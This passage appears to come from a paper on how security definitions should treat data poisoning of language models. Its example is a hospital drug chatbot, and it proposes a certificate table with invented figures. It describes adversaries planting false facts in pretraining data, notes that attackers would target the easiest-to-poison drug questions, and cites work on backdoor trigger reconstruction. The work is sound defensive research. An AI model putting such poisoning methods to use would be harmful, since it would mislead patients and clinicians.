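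A game for implanted false facts could borrow the idea by fixing the honest corpus, drawing a question at random, and then letting the adversary plant its text. That would measure how many of a hospital's questions are vulnerable. The game would also have to limit the adversary, as Christiano and colleagues do through ε, because an adversary that can rewrite everything wins on any question. Real attackers, however, choose their questions instead of drawing them at random. If 2% of drug questions are easy to poison, a random draw selects one of them in one game out of 50, but a person who wants to hurt patients will start with them.

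### What a definition should state if it keeps the exclusion

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) is a good example of disclosing an assumption. Its security game gives the defender labelled examples of inputs that do and do not set off a backdoor. The paper notes that defenders may not be able to get such examples, which in practice come from deliberate testing or from investigations after an attack. It also states openly that its results concern only whether a defender who has them can reconstruct the trigger.

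An AI security definition that excludes planted answers could be just as explicit. A certificate for the hospital's chatbot might look like this, with invented details.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Which rounds of training the adversary can alter | Pretraining only |
| How much it can change | It can add up to 250 documents and delete none |
| Which wins ψ cancels | Those where planted documents outnumber honest ones on the question |
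| The adversary's advantage with and without ψ | 0.03 with, 0.60 without |
| Which questions the result covers | Interactions among the 500 drugs the hospital prescribes most |
| Who answers for the data | A named organisation for each round of training |

A developer should publish both advantages, because the 0.03 alone would hide how much of the apparent security came from cancelling wins. Restricting the questions also makes it possible to estimate the numbers, because pharmacists can write an answer key for drug interactions.

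The last row matters most if the argument for the exclusion is that data selection is somebody else's job, because then somebody must actually have that job. A certificate could name one responsible party for each round of training: the developer for pretraining, perhaps a contractor for fine-tuning, and the hospital if it trains the chatbot further on its own records. Where a developer relies on a public archive that comes with no guarantee about its contents, the certificate should name the developer. The responsible party could have a duty to record where each document came from, keep hashes that reveal later changes, and investigate when a user reports a false answer, though it could not promise that every page is true.

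The exclusion could also have a time limit, much as some wins after a key theft count again under post-compromise security. A planted claim about the antibiotic could count as a trivial win on the day a pharmacist discovers it, but as a real win if the chatbot is still repeating it six months after the hospital reported it.
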